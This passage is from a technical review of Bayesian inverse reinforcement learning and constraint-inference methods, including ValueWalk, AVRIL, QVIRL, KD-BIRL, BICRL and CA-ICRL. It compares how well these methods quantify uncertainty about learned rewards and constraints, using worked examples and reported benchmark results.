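4. Accept or reject the Q-values and rewards together.

The prior is over rewards but the walk moves through Q-values, so step 3 needs a conversion factor. If a person stays in one state forever and γ = 0.9, the reward is a tenth of the Q-value. A range of Q-values ten units wide then maps to a range of rewards one unit wide, so the density over Q-values is a tenth of the density over rewards. In general, the factor is the determinant of $I - \gamma\bar P$, where $\bar P$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state and action to the next under the best policy. The factor changes only when some state's best action changes, and Bajgar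 and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant difference to the samples.

ValueWalk took 0.20 seconds per effective sample with nine states, 0.71 with 36 and 0.77 with 144. With 144 states, a thousand effective samples take ValueWalk 13 minutes and PolicyWalk nearly three days.

In larger environments, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that computes Q-values from a description of the state. It then computes the rewards at a chosen set of points and applies the prior only there. On three standard control tasks (balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft), ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours to train, while the approximate method AVRIL took one to five minutes.

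### AVRIL and its single Q-function

AVRIL is fast because it replaces sampling with optimisation, an approach called variational inference. The user picks a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and the computer searches for the member $q$ that is closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The denominator of Bayes' rule is the same for every $q$, so the search can ignore it and maximise

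$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(D\mid R)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,P(R)\big)$$

The first term favours rewards that explain the behaviour, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior. Computing the first term still requires the Q-values of every reward function that $q$ might produce.

Chan and van der Schaar avoided that planning by training two neural networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward, and the other gives a single Q-function. They call this "theoretically suspect", because a Q-function belongs to one reward function and can't represent a whole distribution. To keep the two networks consistent, AVRIL maximises a sum over the demonstrated steps:

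$$\sum_{D}\Big[\log P(a\mid s,Q) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,P\big) + \lambda\log q\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big)\Big]$$

The expression inside the last bracket is the reward that the Q-function implies, and λ sets how strongly $q$ must agree with it. This third term causes the problem because it pushes AVRIL to shrink the variance. The density of a Gaussian at a fixed point is highest when the Gaussian is centred there and extremely narrow.

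We can work out how much. Suppose the mean of $q$ equals the implied reward, and let σ be the standard deviation of $q$ and σ₀ that of the prior. The parts of the objective that depend on σ are

$$(1-\lambda)\log\sigma - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

If λ is below 1, the optimal variance is (1 − λ)σ₀². If λ is 1 or more, the objective keeps improving as σ shrinks to zero, and AVRIL returns a point estimate. So raising λ from 0 to 1 moves the result from the prior to a single reward function.

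The amount of data has no such effect. All three terms are inside the sum over demonstrated steps, so recording every trip ten times multiplies the objective by ten but does not move its maximum. For our driver, AVRIL would return the same distribution after four trips as after forty in the same proportions, whereas the exact 90% interval shrinks from [−0.65, 2.49] to [0.50, 1.67].

In their 2026 paper on a newer method, Bajgar and colleagues tested AVRIL in a world with nine states, where a sampler could compute the correct posterior. With λ = 0.2, AVRIL's standard deviation for the reward was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, while the correct standard deviations were between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, it was almost zero in eight states, and with λ = 0.1 the result was essentially the prior. The collapse began well below λ = 1, perhaps because each state's reward had to agree with the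 rewards implied by five different actions, which would move the threshold to 0.2. Chan and van der Schaar do not explain how to choose λ.

The main evaluation of AVRIL used intensive-care records, where it predicted whether clinicians would put a patient on a ventilator or give antibiotics. It was more accurate than the other methods tested, and its learned reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average. But the records contain no true reward to compare with the posterior.

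They also show a grid world in which AVRIL's standard deviation is high where the expert never went. The objective would produce this pattern whatever the correct widths were, because it narrows $q$ only at the demonstrated steps. In their 2024 paper, Bajgar and colleagues found a related problem in a grid with a dangerous square that the expert avoided. AVRIL gave that square about the same reward as most others because it never appeared in the demonstrations. A version with access to how moves lead from one square to the next corrected this.

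Other variational methods can have a similar problem with scale. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its objective from Bayes' rule, but balances closeness to the prior against a penalty for violating first-order stochastic dominance, a way of ranking whole distributions of returns. If that penalty replaces a log-likelihood, its scale affects the width of the resulting distribution, as β did in Choi and Kim's general posterior.

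### A distribution over Q-values

QVIRL (August 2026) also uses variational inference, but puts the distribution on the Q-values. For each state and action, a neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of the Q-value and a short list of numbers called an embedding. State–action pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated Q-values.

These correlations matter because choices depend only on differences between Q-values, so we can learn the gap between the roads from the trips but very little about the overall level. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that when variables are correlated, a Gaussian approximation without correlations cannot match both the standard deviation of each variable and its standard deviation once the others are known. Suppose two Q-values each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Once we know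 one of them, the other has a standard deviation of only 0.44. The usual variational objective matches the 0.44, which makes each Q-value look more than twice as certain as it is.

The correlations also determine the uncertainty about rewards. When an action leads to one certain next state, whose best Q-value we call $V'$, the variance of the reward is

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_Q^2 - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,V') + \gamma^2\sigma_{V'}^2$$

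If $Q$ and $V'$ both have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.9, and γ = 0.9, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.87. Without the correlation, it would be 2.69. AVRIL uses a single Q-function, which amounts to setting both variances to zero, so the equation gives a single reward with no uncertainty.

QVIRL needs two more approximations. One is for the largest of several Gaussian Q-values, which is not Gaussian. QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian of approximately the same mean and variance, using a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger one has a mean of 0.56. Bajgar and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that takes the Q-value with the highest mean. In this example the rule would give a mean of 0, which underestimates the value of the next state and so overestimates the reward for reaching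 it. They found that it still worked well in most cases.

QVIRL's other approximation changes the likelihood term in the variational objective above. That objective averages the logarithm of the likelihood over $q$. QVIRL instead averages the probability of each choice over $q$, takes the logarithm, and sums over the choices. The total depends only on the average probability of each choice, so a wide distribution scores as well as a narrow one that gives the same averages.

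We can see the effect on our driver, using a Gaussian prior with the same standard deviation as the prior in the first section. Minimising the loss that Bajgar and colleagues print gives a 90% interval for the gap between the roads of about −1.9 to 3.7 after four trips, and −1.2 to 4.0 after forty. Both are much wider than the exact intervals, and ten times as much data barely narrows them. Wide intervals are safer than AVRIL's narrow ones, but a method that uses this loss can keep making queries that earlier data should already have answered. In the nine-state world, QVIRL's means and variances roughly matched the sampler's, so the effect may be smaller in other problems.

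### The coverage test

For the coverage test mentioned in the first section, Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random worlds, each an 8-by-8 grid. They drew each square's reward from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and made some squares end the episode. A simulated expert with β = 2 then gave five demonstrations of five steps each. The reference was 5,000 posterior samples drawn by ValueWalk in each world. Bajgar and colleagues gave AVRIL an advantage by choosing the λ that brought it closest to the reference in ten other worlds.

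| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's true choice probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's rewards | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted choices | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The fourth row measures how far, on average, probability would have to move along the reward scale to turn one distribution into the other. The last row is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of actions.

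A Gaussian interval with the right centre but only 43% of the correct width would contain the truth 52% of the time. If all of AVRIL's posteriors were too narrow by that factor, their average log density would be about −3.9. The measured average of −7.57 is much worse, so some of the posteriors must be far narrower than that or have badly wrong centres.

QVIRL matches the sampler on coverage, but the test is fairly easy. The demonstrations visit at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the learner's prior is the same Gaussian that generated the rewards. If a method ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior, its 90% intervals would also contain the true reward 90% of the time. Its average log density would be −2.52, only slightly worse than the exact posterior's −2.43, so the demonstrations raised the density at the true reward by only about 9% in a typical square. The test mainly shows that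 QVIRL doesn't become too confident when it has little data. It is a weaker test of whether QVIRL learns the right amount from the data it has, and on predicted choices QVIRL is nearly as far from the reference as AVRIL.

Average coverage also hides differences between squares because, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out, Bayesian intervals are not generally calibrated for each particular true value. If the demonstrations give no information about a square, its 90% interval runs from −5.9 to 3.9, so it always contains true rewards in that range and always misses higher ones. Only one square in twenty has a reward above 3.9, but those squares are the most important for a planner to find.

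Bajgar and colleagues report only one interval width, but a distribution can have accurate 90% intervals and inaccurate 50% ones. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes a more complete check. For each simulated problem, it computes the posterior probability that the quantity is below its true value. Over many problems, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

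Even a complete check of this kind tests only the computation. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) says that the calibration it measures is "limited exclusively to the computational aspect of our analysis". In the 100 worlds, the model of the expert was correct by construction, because the expert chose according to the Boltzmann model and the learner knew β and the effects of each move. Someone applying the method to a real person would have to guess β and might have the wrong model altogether.

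The prior was also almost exactly right. The one mismatch is that Bajgar and colleagues made episodes end at the 10% of squares with the highest rewards. The learner was given the locations of these squares, but its prior didn't treat them as more likely to have high rewards. This may be why ValueWalk's coverage was 88.8% (standard error 0.4 points), slightly below 90%.

The QVIRL paper does not report coverage in larger environments, although the simulated spacecraft landing also has a known reward function. In the small grids, Bayes' rule fixes how much closeness to the prior counts relative to fit to the demonstrations. In larger environments, QVIRL sets this weight with a tuning parameter, also called λ. For the spacecraft, the paper sets the prior's standard deviation to 50 to match the size of the true rewards, then lets training adjust it. The 90% result therefore doesn't show how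 accurate QVIRL's intervals are in the environments where people would need a scalable method.

### Policies, questions and Atari games

A smaller example from the same paper shows how an agent can use a good posterior. The agent knows the reward of every square in a small grid except one, which is on the shortest route to the goal. Planning with the posterior mean gives a Q-value of 8.0 for the short route and 5.2 for the route around the unknown square. If the agent instead values the unknown square at two standard deviations below its mean, the short route has a Q-value of 2.7 and the agent goes around.

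In the 100 worlds, Bajgar and colleagues compared policies that maximise the average return with policies that maximise CVaR, here the average return over the worst 10% of reward functions in the posterior. They scaled the returns so that 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy under the true reward. The last two columns use ValueWalk's posterior as the reference.

| Policy | True return | Average over the posterior | Average over the worst 10% |
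|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

QVIRL's mean policy earned almost as much as ValueWalk's under the true reward. But QVIRL's risk-averse policy earned 16.8 points less on average than its mean policy and only 0.7 points more in the worst cases, a gain smaller than the standard error. With ValueWalk's posterior, the risk-averse policy earned 4.4 points less on average and 2.2 more in the worst cases. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL's posterior is less accurate in its tails. A coverage rate for 90% intervals is a poor measure of the tails' shape.

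The best policy for the true reward scores poorly in the worst cases because it crosses squares that the expert never visited, where the posterior gives some probability to large negative rewards. The 25 observed steps are not enough to rule those rewards out.

Choosing which demonstrations to request is a different test of a posterior, because the choice depends on where the posterior is uncertain. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used samplers after finding AVRIL's uncertainty estimates unreliable for making this choice. In the 2026 experiments, the learner chose starting squares for up to 30 further demonstrations by expected information gain about the reward. QVIRL's results nearly matched ValueWalk's, while AVRIL's were much worse and stopped improving after about ten demonstrations. AVRIL also had to solve a planning problem for every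 sampled reward function, because it gives no uncertainty about Q-values. In the spacecraft task, QVIRL learned much faster from demonstrations chosen by information gain or value at risk than from ones chosen at random, but there was no exact posterior to compare with QVIRL's.

QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn directly from screen images. In tests on two Atari games, each method learned from 20 recorded games by a strong simulated player. QVIRL scored 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, while IQ-Learn, which returns a single Q-function, scored 20.0 and 740. The differences between these two methods are within the margin of error in both games. AVRIL scored −5.2 in Pong and 658 in Space Invaders.

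The methods differed more in how well they predicted the player's moves in games they had not seen. In Pong, the log-likelihood was −2.09 for QVIRL, −8.79 for AVRIL and −12.43 for IQ-Learn. A log-likelihood of −12 means giving the player's actual move a probability of about one in 160,000, so the other methods were often sure of the wrong move. QVIRL's predictions were far less overconfident. Its likelihood averages over its uncertainty, which limits the penalty for a wrong prediction. But if these are averages per move and the games used the standard set of six actions, guessing at random would score −1.79, slightly better than QVIRL.

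### KD-BIRL and the Gibbs sampler

A different way to avoid planning is to learn the likelihood from other people whose rewards we already know. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, have in mind clinicians who write down their treatment goals. Their method estimates how likely a choice is under a candidate reward function $R$ from the recorded choices $(s_j,a_j)$ of people with known reward functions $R_j$:

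$$\hat p(s,a\mid R) = \frac{\sum_j K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)\,K'(R,R_j)}{\sum_j K'(R,R_j)}$$

The functions $K$ and $K'$ are large when their two inputs are similar, so the people whose rewards are closest to $R$ count the most. The method doesn't require planning or a formula for how people choose, so it doesn't need β.

However, it predicts poorly for rewards unlike those in the training data. Suppose the training data covers two other drivers. One values the fast road at 1 more than the scenic road and takes it 73% of the time, and the other values it at 1 less and takes it 27% of the time. If a candidate reward values the two roads equally, the estimate is 50%, the same as under the Boltzmann model. If it values the fast road at 3 more, the estimate is still 73%, because the first driver is the closest match, but the Boltzmann model gives 95%. The data therefore can't rule out very large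 gaps between the two roads' values, and the posterior keeps whatever weight the prior gave them.

Mandyam and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, KD-BIRL's posterior concentrates on the reward functions that predict the same behaviour as the true one. The result requires training examples that cover the whole range of possible rewards, which is difficult when there are many unknowns. In a 5-by-5 grid with 25 separate rewards, KD-BIRL found the goal but got the rewards of some other squares wrong. For larger problems, they therefore describe rewards with a few weights. In a simulated sepsis ward, they compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. With fewer than 1,000 expert observations, KD-BIRL's reward functions led to better treatment policies than AVRIL's.

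The KD-BIRL paper also shows that the method's posterior in a four-square grid is more concentrated around the true rewards than that of Ramachandran and Amir's method. KD-BIRL's extra training data could justify a narrower posterior, but an error in the estimated likelihood could also produce one. A coverage test would help to tell these explanations apart, but the paper does not report one.

The parallel sampler of Katupilla and Lakshminath keeps the Boltzmann model and the planning step, and also infers how many kinds of expert produced the demonstrations. In each sweep, it reassigns every demonstration to a group, favoring larger groups, and then proposes a small change to each group's reward weights. With two kinds of expert, it sorted every demonstration correctly after 500 sweeps. At the same settings, the grouping score was only 0.46 after 300 sweeps, so stopping then would have given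 a misleading posterior.

Katupilla and Lakshminath also report the distance between the recovered and true reward weights, after scaling both to length 1. It was 1.355 in the run that sorted every demonstration correctly. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are 1.41 apart, so the recovered weights were nearly perpendicular to the true ones. A single reward function fitted to everyone by maximum entropy was slightly closer, at 1.194. When they split the work across more processes, the distance stayed between about 1.15 and 1.37, and they took this stability as a sign that each process was inferring rewards accurately.

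The experiment itself may explain part of the error. One kind of expert liked blue objects, but the randomly generated grid contained none, so no demonstration could show how much that expert valued them. As with the ferry, the posterior for that weight should be as wide as its prior. Katupilla and Lakshminath report one set of weights for each group and no intervals, so readers can't tell which weights the demonstrations determined.

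## How do methods that learn constraints handle uncertainty?

While the methods so far infer what a person wants, a related group assumes the reward is known and infers which rules the person obeys. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two bridges that lead to a goal. The lower bridge is the better route, but a lion occupies it, so the expert takes the upper one. A robot trained in a simulator without the lion would take the lower bridge. If the robot sees the expert's detour, it can conclude that the lower bridge is off limits without knowing why.

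### What avoidance reveals

These methods assume that the demonstrator maximises reward within a cost budget $\epsilon$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\epsilon$$

The cost $c$ is never negative, so if $\epsilon$ is zero, the demonstrator never does anything that has a cost, and the constraint is called hard. If $\epsilon$ is positive, the constraint is soft, and some trips may have a cost as long as the average stays within the budget. The learner is given $r$ and tries to recover $c$ from the demonstrator's behavior.

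A penalty in the reward function could explain the same detour, but it would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with two paths worth 10 and 9, where the expert always takes the one worth 9. Either a ban on the path worth 10 or a penalty of 1.5 for taking it would explain this choice. If the other path is worth only 8 in a new environment, an agent with the penalty values the first path at 8.5 and takes it, while an agent with the ban still avoids it.

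If the assumed reward is wrong, the inferred constraints can be wrong too. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) assumes a known reward because many combinations of rewards and constraints produce the same behaviour. If a driver takes the long way round for the view, but the assumed reward counts only travel time, the learner will infer a ban on the short way. Mistakes by the demonstrator can also lead to false constraints, since the learner looks for constraints that make the mistakes optimal. Even with the right reward, more than one constraint can fit the same behaviour. Liu and colleagues show three different forbidden regions that each explain the same detour.

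### The greedy algorithm

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add constraints to the maximum entropy model. A trajectory $\tau$ that obeys the constraint set $C$ has probability

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(C)}$$

and any other trajectory has probability zero. $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\tau)}$ over the trajectories that obey $C$.

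Suppose a driver can reach town by a tunnel, a bridge, a ring road or a mountain pass, and that we know their rewards to be 2, 1, 0 and −3. Without any rules, the driver would take the tunnel on 66% of trips, the bridge on 24%, the ring road on 9% and the pass on 0.4%. We see one trip, on the ring road. Banning any of the other routes makes $Z$ smaller and this trip more probable, so the best-fitting explanation is always a ban on everything the demonstrator did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this trivial answer by adding one constraint at a time and stopping early:

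1. Start with no constraints. For each state, action and feature, compute the share of trips that would include it at least once.
2. Discard the candidates that appear in any demonstration. Of the rest, pick the one that rules out the largest share of the expected trips.
3. Compute how much this constraint would reduce the KL divergence between the observed trips and the predicted ones. If the reduction is no more than a threshold, stop.
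4. Otherwise add the constraint, recompute the shares and return to step 2.

Finding the best combination of constraints is NP-hard, but they can be chosen greedily, one at a time. Two greedy choices rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best pair, and larger greedy sets always rule out at least 63% as much as the best set of the same size.

In this model, a constraint that rules out a share $m$ of the remaining trips reduces the divergence by $-\log(1-m)$. The threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry use in their examples therefore requires a constraint to rule out at least 9.5% of the remaining trips. In our example, the algorithm bans the tunnel and then the bridge, which makes up 72% of the remaining trips. The pass makes up 4.7% of the trips left after that, so the algorithm stops and treats the pass as allowed.

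The algorithm would give the same answer after ten trips on the ring road as after one. Scobee and Sastry chose the KL divergence because it depends on the distribution of trips and not on their number, which makes the threshold easier to set. With Bayes' rule, the posterior after ten trips would differ from the posterior after one. The last two columns of the table assume a prior probability of one half that each unused route is banned.

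| Route | Reward | Greedy answer, after 1 or 10 trips | Posterior probability of a ban, 1 trip | Posterior probability of a ban, 10 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 2 | Ban | 86% | Over 99.99% |
| Bridge | 1 | Ban | 75% | Over 99.99% |
| Ring road | 0 | No ban | 0% | 0% |
| Mountain pass | −3 | No ban | 51% | 62% |

After one trip, there is still a 25% chance that the bridge is open and the driver didn't take it. The pass has the same problem as the ferry, because the driver would hardly ever use it even if it were open. When the ring road is shut, a planner that relies on the greedy answer would send a car over the pass with no good evidence that this is allowed.

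Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed a real constraint in one test and inferred false ones in others. In a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, it found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The simulated agents would almost never have made that move anyway, because the goal lay to the right. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the data closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false. In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle, the algorithm found the obstacle, along with three constraints that did not exist.

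### Neural constraints

Checking every state and action separately is impractical when they vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of constraints with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, whose output is near 1 for allowed behaviour and near 0 for forbidden behaviour. Training alternates between finding a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint and updating $\zeta$, raising it where the expert goes and lowering it where only the policy goes. A penalty on outputs below 1 discourages unnecessary constraints.

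They tested the method on simulated robots, including a four-legged one with 113 state variables, in environments that ended an episode if the robot moved too far backwards. The method learned to perform as well as the expert. The learned constraint also worked for a different robot and for a version of the four-legged robot with two disabled legs.

The network's output looks like a probability but is a point estimate. The training data contain only places that the expert or the policy visited, so the output elsewhere depends on how the network happens to generalise. In the Bayesian treatment, the prior would at least set the probability in those places explicitly.

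### Missed constraints and spurious ones

A missed constraint can cause an accident, whereas a spurious one usually only wastes time or money. If taking the bridge gains 1 when it is allowed and loses $L$ when it is banned, it is worth taking on average only if the probability of a ban is below $1/(1+L)$. That threshold is 9% for a loss of 10 and 0.1% for a loss of 1,000. A method that reports only the more probable answer treats the bridge as allowed whenever the probability of a ban is below 50%, which is the right threshold only if both errors are equally bad.

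Spurious constraints can still reduce performance. In transfer tests, robots using two simpler methods never broke the true constraint but earned less reward than a robot that ignored constraints. Anwar and colleagues, who ran the tests, suggest that these methods had forbidden too much for the robots to do their tasks. A spurious constraint can also be dangerous if it rules out an escape, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder in an emergency. The planner therefore needs a probability for each constraint, rather than a rule that forbids everything uncertain.

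### A posterior over constraints

Scobee and Sastry's method starts with a uniform prior over constraint sets but keeps only a single estimate. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer the whole posterior distribution. Their method, BICRL, marks each state as constrained or not, so a 9-by-9 grid has 2<sup>81</sup> possible constraint sets, about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. According to Liu and colleagues, BICRL samples these sets by MCMC and has to run a planning computation for each proposed set, as Bayesian IRL does.

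BICRL also infers the size of the penalty for a violation, so it can allow for demonstrators who occasionally break a constraint. Suppose the driver can choose only between the tunnel and the ring road, and takes the ring road nine times and the tunnel once. The greedy algorithm has to discard a tunnel ban because one trip broke it. If the penalty for breaking the ban is 5, however, these ten trips are about seven million times more probable with the ban than without it.

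Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and leads to safer policies. It can also learn from fragments of trajectories. Liu and colleagues note that it applies mainly to environments with discrete states, because sampling constraint sets in a continuous space is intractable. Papadimitriou and Brown's later method, from *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024), learns from ranked groups of demonstrations instead. It doesn't need to compute a new policy at each iteration, and it can infer that some violations are worse than others.

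*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces VICRL, a variational inference method for continuous environments. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a Beta distribution over a feasibility value $\phi$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means the action is fully allowed.

Liu and colleagues explain that VICRL approximates the usual penalty for moving away from the prior by summing it over the state–action pairs in the data. As with AVRIL, including ten copies of every demonstration would therefore not change the result.

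Another approach in the survey measures how much a model's predictions change when training randomly switches off parts of the network. If one version gives a path a 90% chance of being safe and another gives it 10%, their disagreement amounts to 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If both give it 50%, the disagreement is zero. The method reduces this uncertainty by adding labeled trajectories from a generative model to the training data. This can make the predictions agree, but if the generator learned only from the same demonstrations, its labels add no evidence about what the demonstrator would refuse to do.

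### From the mean to a quantile

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that methods that infer a distribution over constraints often give the planner only the mean, which doesn't show how much data it is based on.

Their example is a car changing lanes, where $\phi$ is the fraction of people who would judge the manoeuvre safe. If we start with a flat prior and eight people judge it safe, our belief about $\phi$ is the distribution Beta(9,1). If 89 people judge it safe and nine judge it unsafe, it is Beta(90,10). Both distributions have a mean of 0.9, but their 10% quantiles are about 0.77 and 0.86, so we can be 90% sure that at least 77% of people would accept the manoeuvre in the first case and at least 86% in the second. If the car may change lanes only when at least 80% of people would approve, a rule that uses the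 mean allows both manoeuvres, but one that uses the 10% quantile allows only the second.

Subramanian and colleagues' method, CA-ICRL, uses such quantiles to learn constraints. The user chooses a confidence level $\lambda$, such as 90%, and the method repeats these steps:

1. Find a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
2. Compare each of the policy's trajectories with every expert trajectory. For each comparison, a neural network outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, which act as fractional votes for "feasible" and "infeasible".
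3. Combine the votes into a Beta distribution, and use its $1-\lambda$ quantile as the feasibility of the trajectory.
4. Adjust the network to make the expert's trajectories more probable under the model.

The aim is to learn a constraint at least as strict as the true one with probability $\lambda$. For the distance between cars with $\lambda = 0.9$, the learned minimum gap should be at least as long as the true minimum safe gap 90% of the time. Subramanian and colleagues reverse the inequality in their version of this example, requiring the true minimum gap to be at least as long as the learned one, which would leave the car too close 90% of the time.

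CA-ICRL also tests whether there are enough demonstrations. With little data, the learner should infer a strict constraint, so its policy earns a low reward. If the reward is below a target, the user collects more demonstrations and tries again. On a simulated walking robot, at a confidence level of 80%, rewards rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 100 to 200 to 300. Higher target rewards required more demonstrations.

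More data doesn't always fix a low reward, because the true constraint may make the target unreachable. If the user tests after each new batch and stops at the first success, the chance of an error can also exceed $1-\lambda$, because each test is another chance to accept a constraint that is too lax by luck.

### Is it a posterior quantile?

CA-ICRL's training searches for the quantile that makes the demonstrations most probable, rather than applying Bayes' rule. The objective depends on the Beta distribution only through this quantile. For example, the 10% quantile of Beta(9,1) and the 30% quantile of Beta(4.7,1) are both 0.77, so a network that outputs the first distribution at 90% confidence fits the demonstrations as well as one that outputs the second at 70%. A flexible enough network could therefore cancel out the user's choice of confidence level.

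The votes limit the network's freedom when there is little data. If each demonstration adds at most one vote to a flat prior, eight demonstrations give at most Beta(9,1), which caps the feasibility at 0.77 at 90% confidence and 0.87 at 70%. With 150 demonstrations, the caps are 0.985 and 0.992, so they hardly constrain the network. The method is therefore more cautious when it has few demonstrations, but its quantile does not come from updating a prior.

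With 150 demonstrations on the walking robot, Subramanian and colleagues tried confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Higher levels led to fewer violations and lower rewards. At 70%, the share of trajectories that violated the constraint fell below 30% in four of five simulated robot environments. The exception was a pendulum task in which every method struggled. CA-ICRL also had fewer violations and higher rewards than the other methods in two driving tasks based on recorded German motorway traffic.

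These violation rates are only indirect evidence for the stated confidence. If the constraint is strict enough 70% of the time and the policy obeys it, the violation rate must be at most 30%. But a learned limit could also pass this test by being slightly too lax every time, yet leading to violations on only 20% of trips. A direct test would repeat the inference on many sets of demonstrations and count how often the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one.

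Subramanian and colleagues also measured calibration on 500 simulated trajectories, half of them feasible. CA-ICRL's predicted probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies than VICRL's in four environments and about as close in the pendulum task. This measure doesn't distinguish Beta(9,1) from Beta(90,10), because both give a predicted probability of 90%.

The method requires a lot of computation because it compares every new trajectory with every demonstration. The simulated robot experiments took an average of 80 hours. Subramanian and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't guarantee a policy that never violates the constraints, and that it assumes the experts never make mistakes.

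### Planning with uncertain constraints

A planner can use the whole distribution by checking each plan against many sampled constraint sets and rejecting plans that violate too many of them. Glen Chou and colleagues published an early method for planning with uncertain constraints in 2020. Liu and colleagues describe it as combining robust optimisation with Bayesian inference, and Subramanian and colleagues note that it needs to know the robot's dynamics. Papadimitriou and colleagues also propose using BICRL's posterior for robust planning and for choosing which demonstrations to request.

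The planner needs whole constraint sets because separate probabilities for each place can be misleading. Suppose a path crosses 20 squares, and each has a 5% chance of being forbidden. If the squares are independent, the path has a 64% chance of breaking a rule. If one obstacle lies somewhere on the path and fills exactly one square, the chance is 100%. If a single rule covers either all 20 squares or none, the chance is 5%. A method that learns a separate distribution for each state and action, as VICRL does, can't distinguish these cases, but a sample of complete constraint sets can.

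How the demonstrator moves also affects the inferred constraint. In Scobee and Sastry's method, if every action in some state is forbidden, the algorithm also forbids any action that is certain to lead there, and it repeats this step backwards. For example, a car driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so it is certain to crash if it is any closer at that speed. A ban on hitting the wall and a ban on being within 25 metres of it at that speed therefore rule out the same trips, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish between them.

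The two bans have different effects on other vehicles. A car with better brakes could safely go closer than 25 metres, so the larger ban would be unnecessary for it. A lorry might need 50 metres to stop, so if its planner checks only whether the current state is forbidden, it would brake too late under the 25-metre ban. A planner can avoid both errors if it is given the vehicle's braking ability and the real rule, which is not to hit the wall.

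### Learning from safe demonstrations alone

Many constraint-learning methods need to try policies that may violate constraints during training. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, simulate the unsafe behaviour instead. Their method uses safe demonstrations to learn a model of how the robot moves. It makes small random changes to the expert's actions and uses the model to predict the results. If a changed sequence would have had a higher reward than the expert's, the method treats it as evidence of a constraint, because an optimal expert would otherwise have chosen it.

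On five simulated robot tasks, the new method reduced average violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from fixed data. On one four-legged robot task, violating steps per 1,000-step episode fell from 87.5 to 2.8, while average reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130. ICSDICE had access to 200,000 additional steps from policies that could break the rules.

In four mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the learned forbidden region with the true one by dividing the area the two share by the area they cover together. The average score was 0.71, against 0.43 for ICSDICE. For every method, they marked the 15% of positions with the highest predicted cost as forbidden, so the score measures how well each method ranks positions, not whether it would set the boundary correctly by itself.

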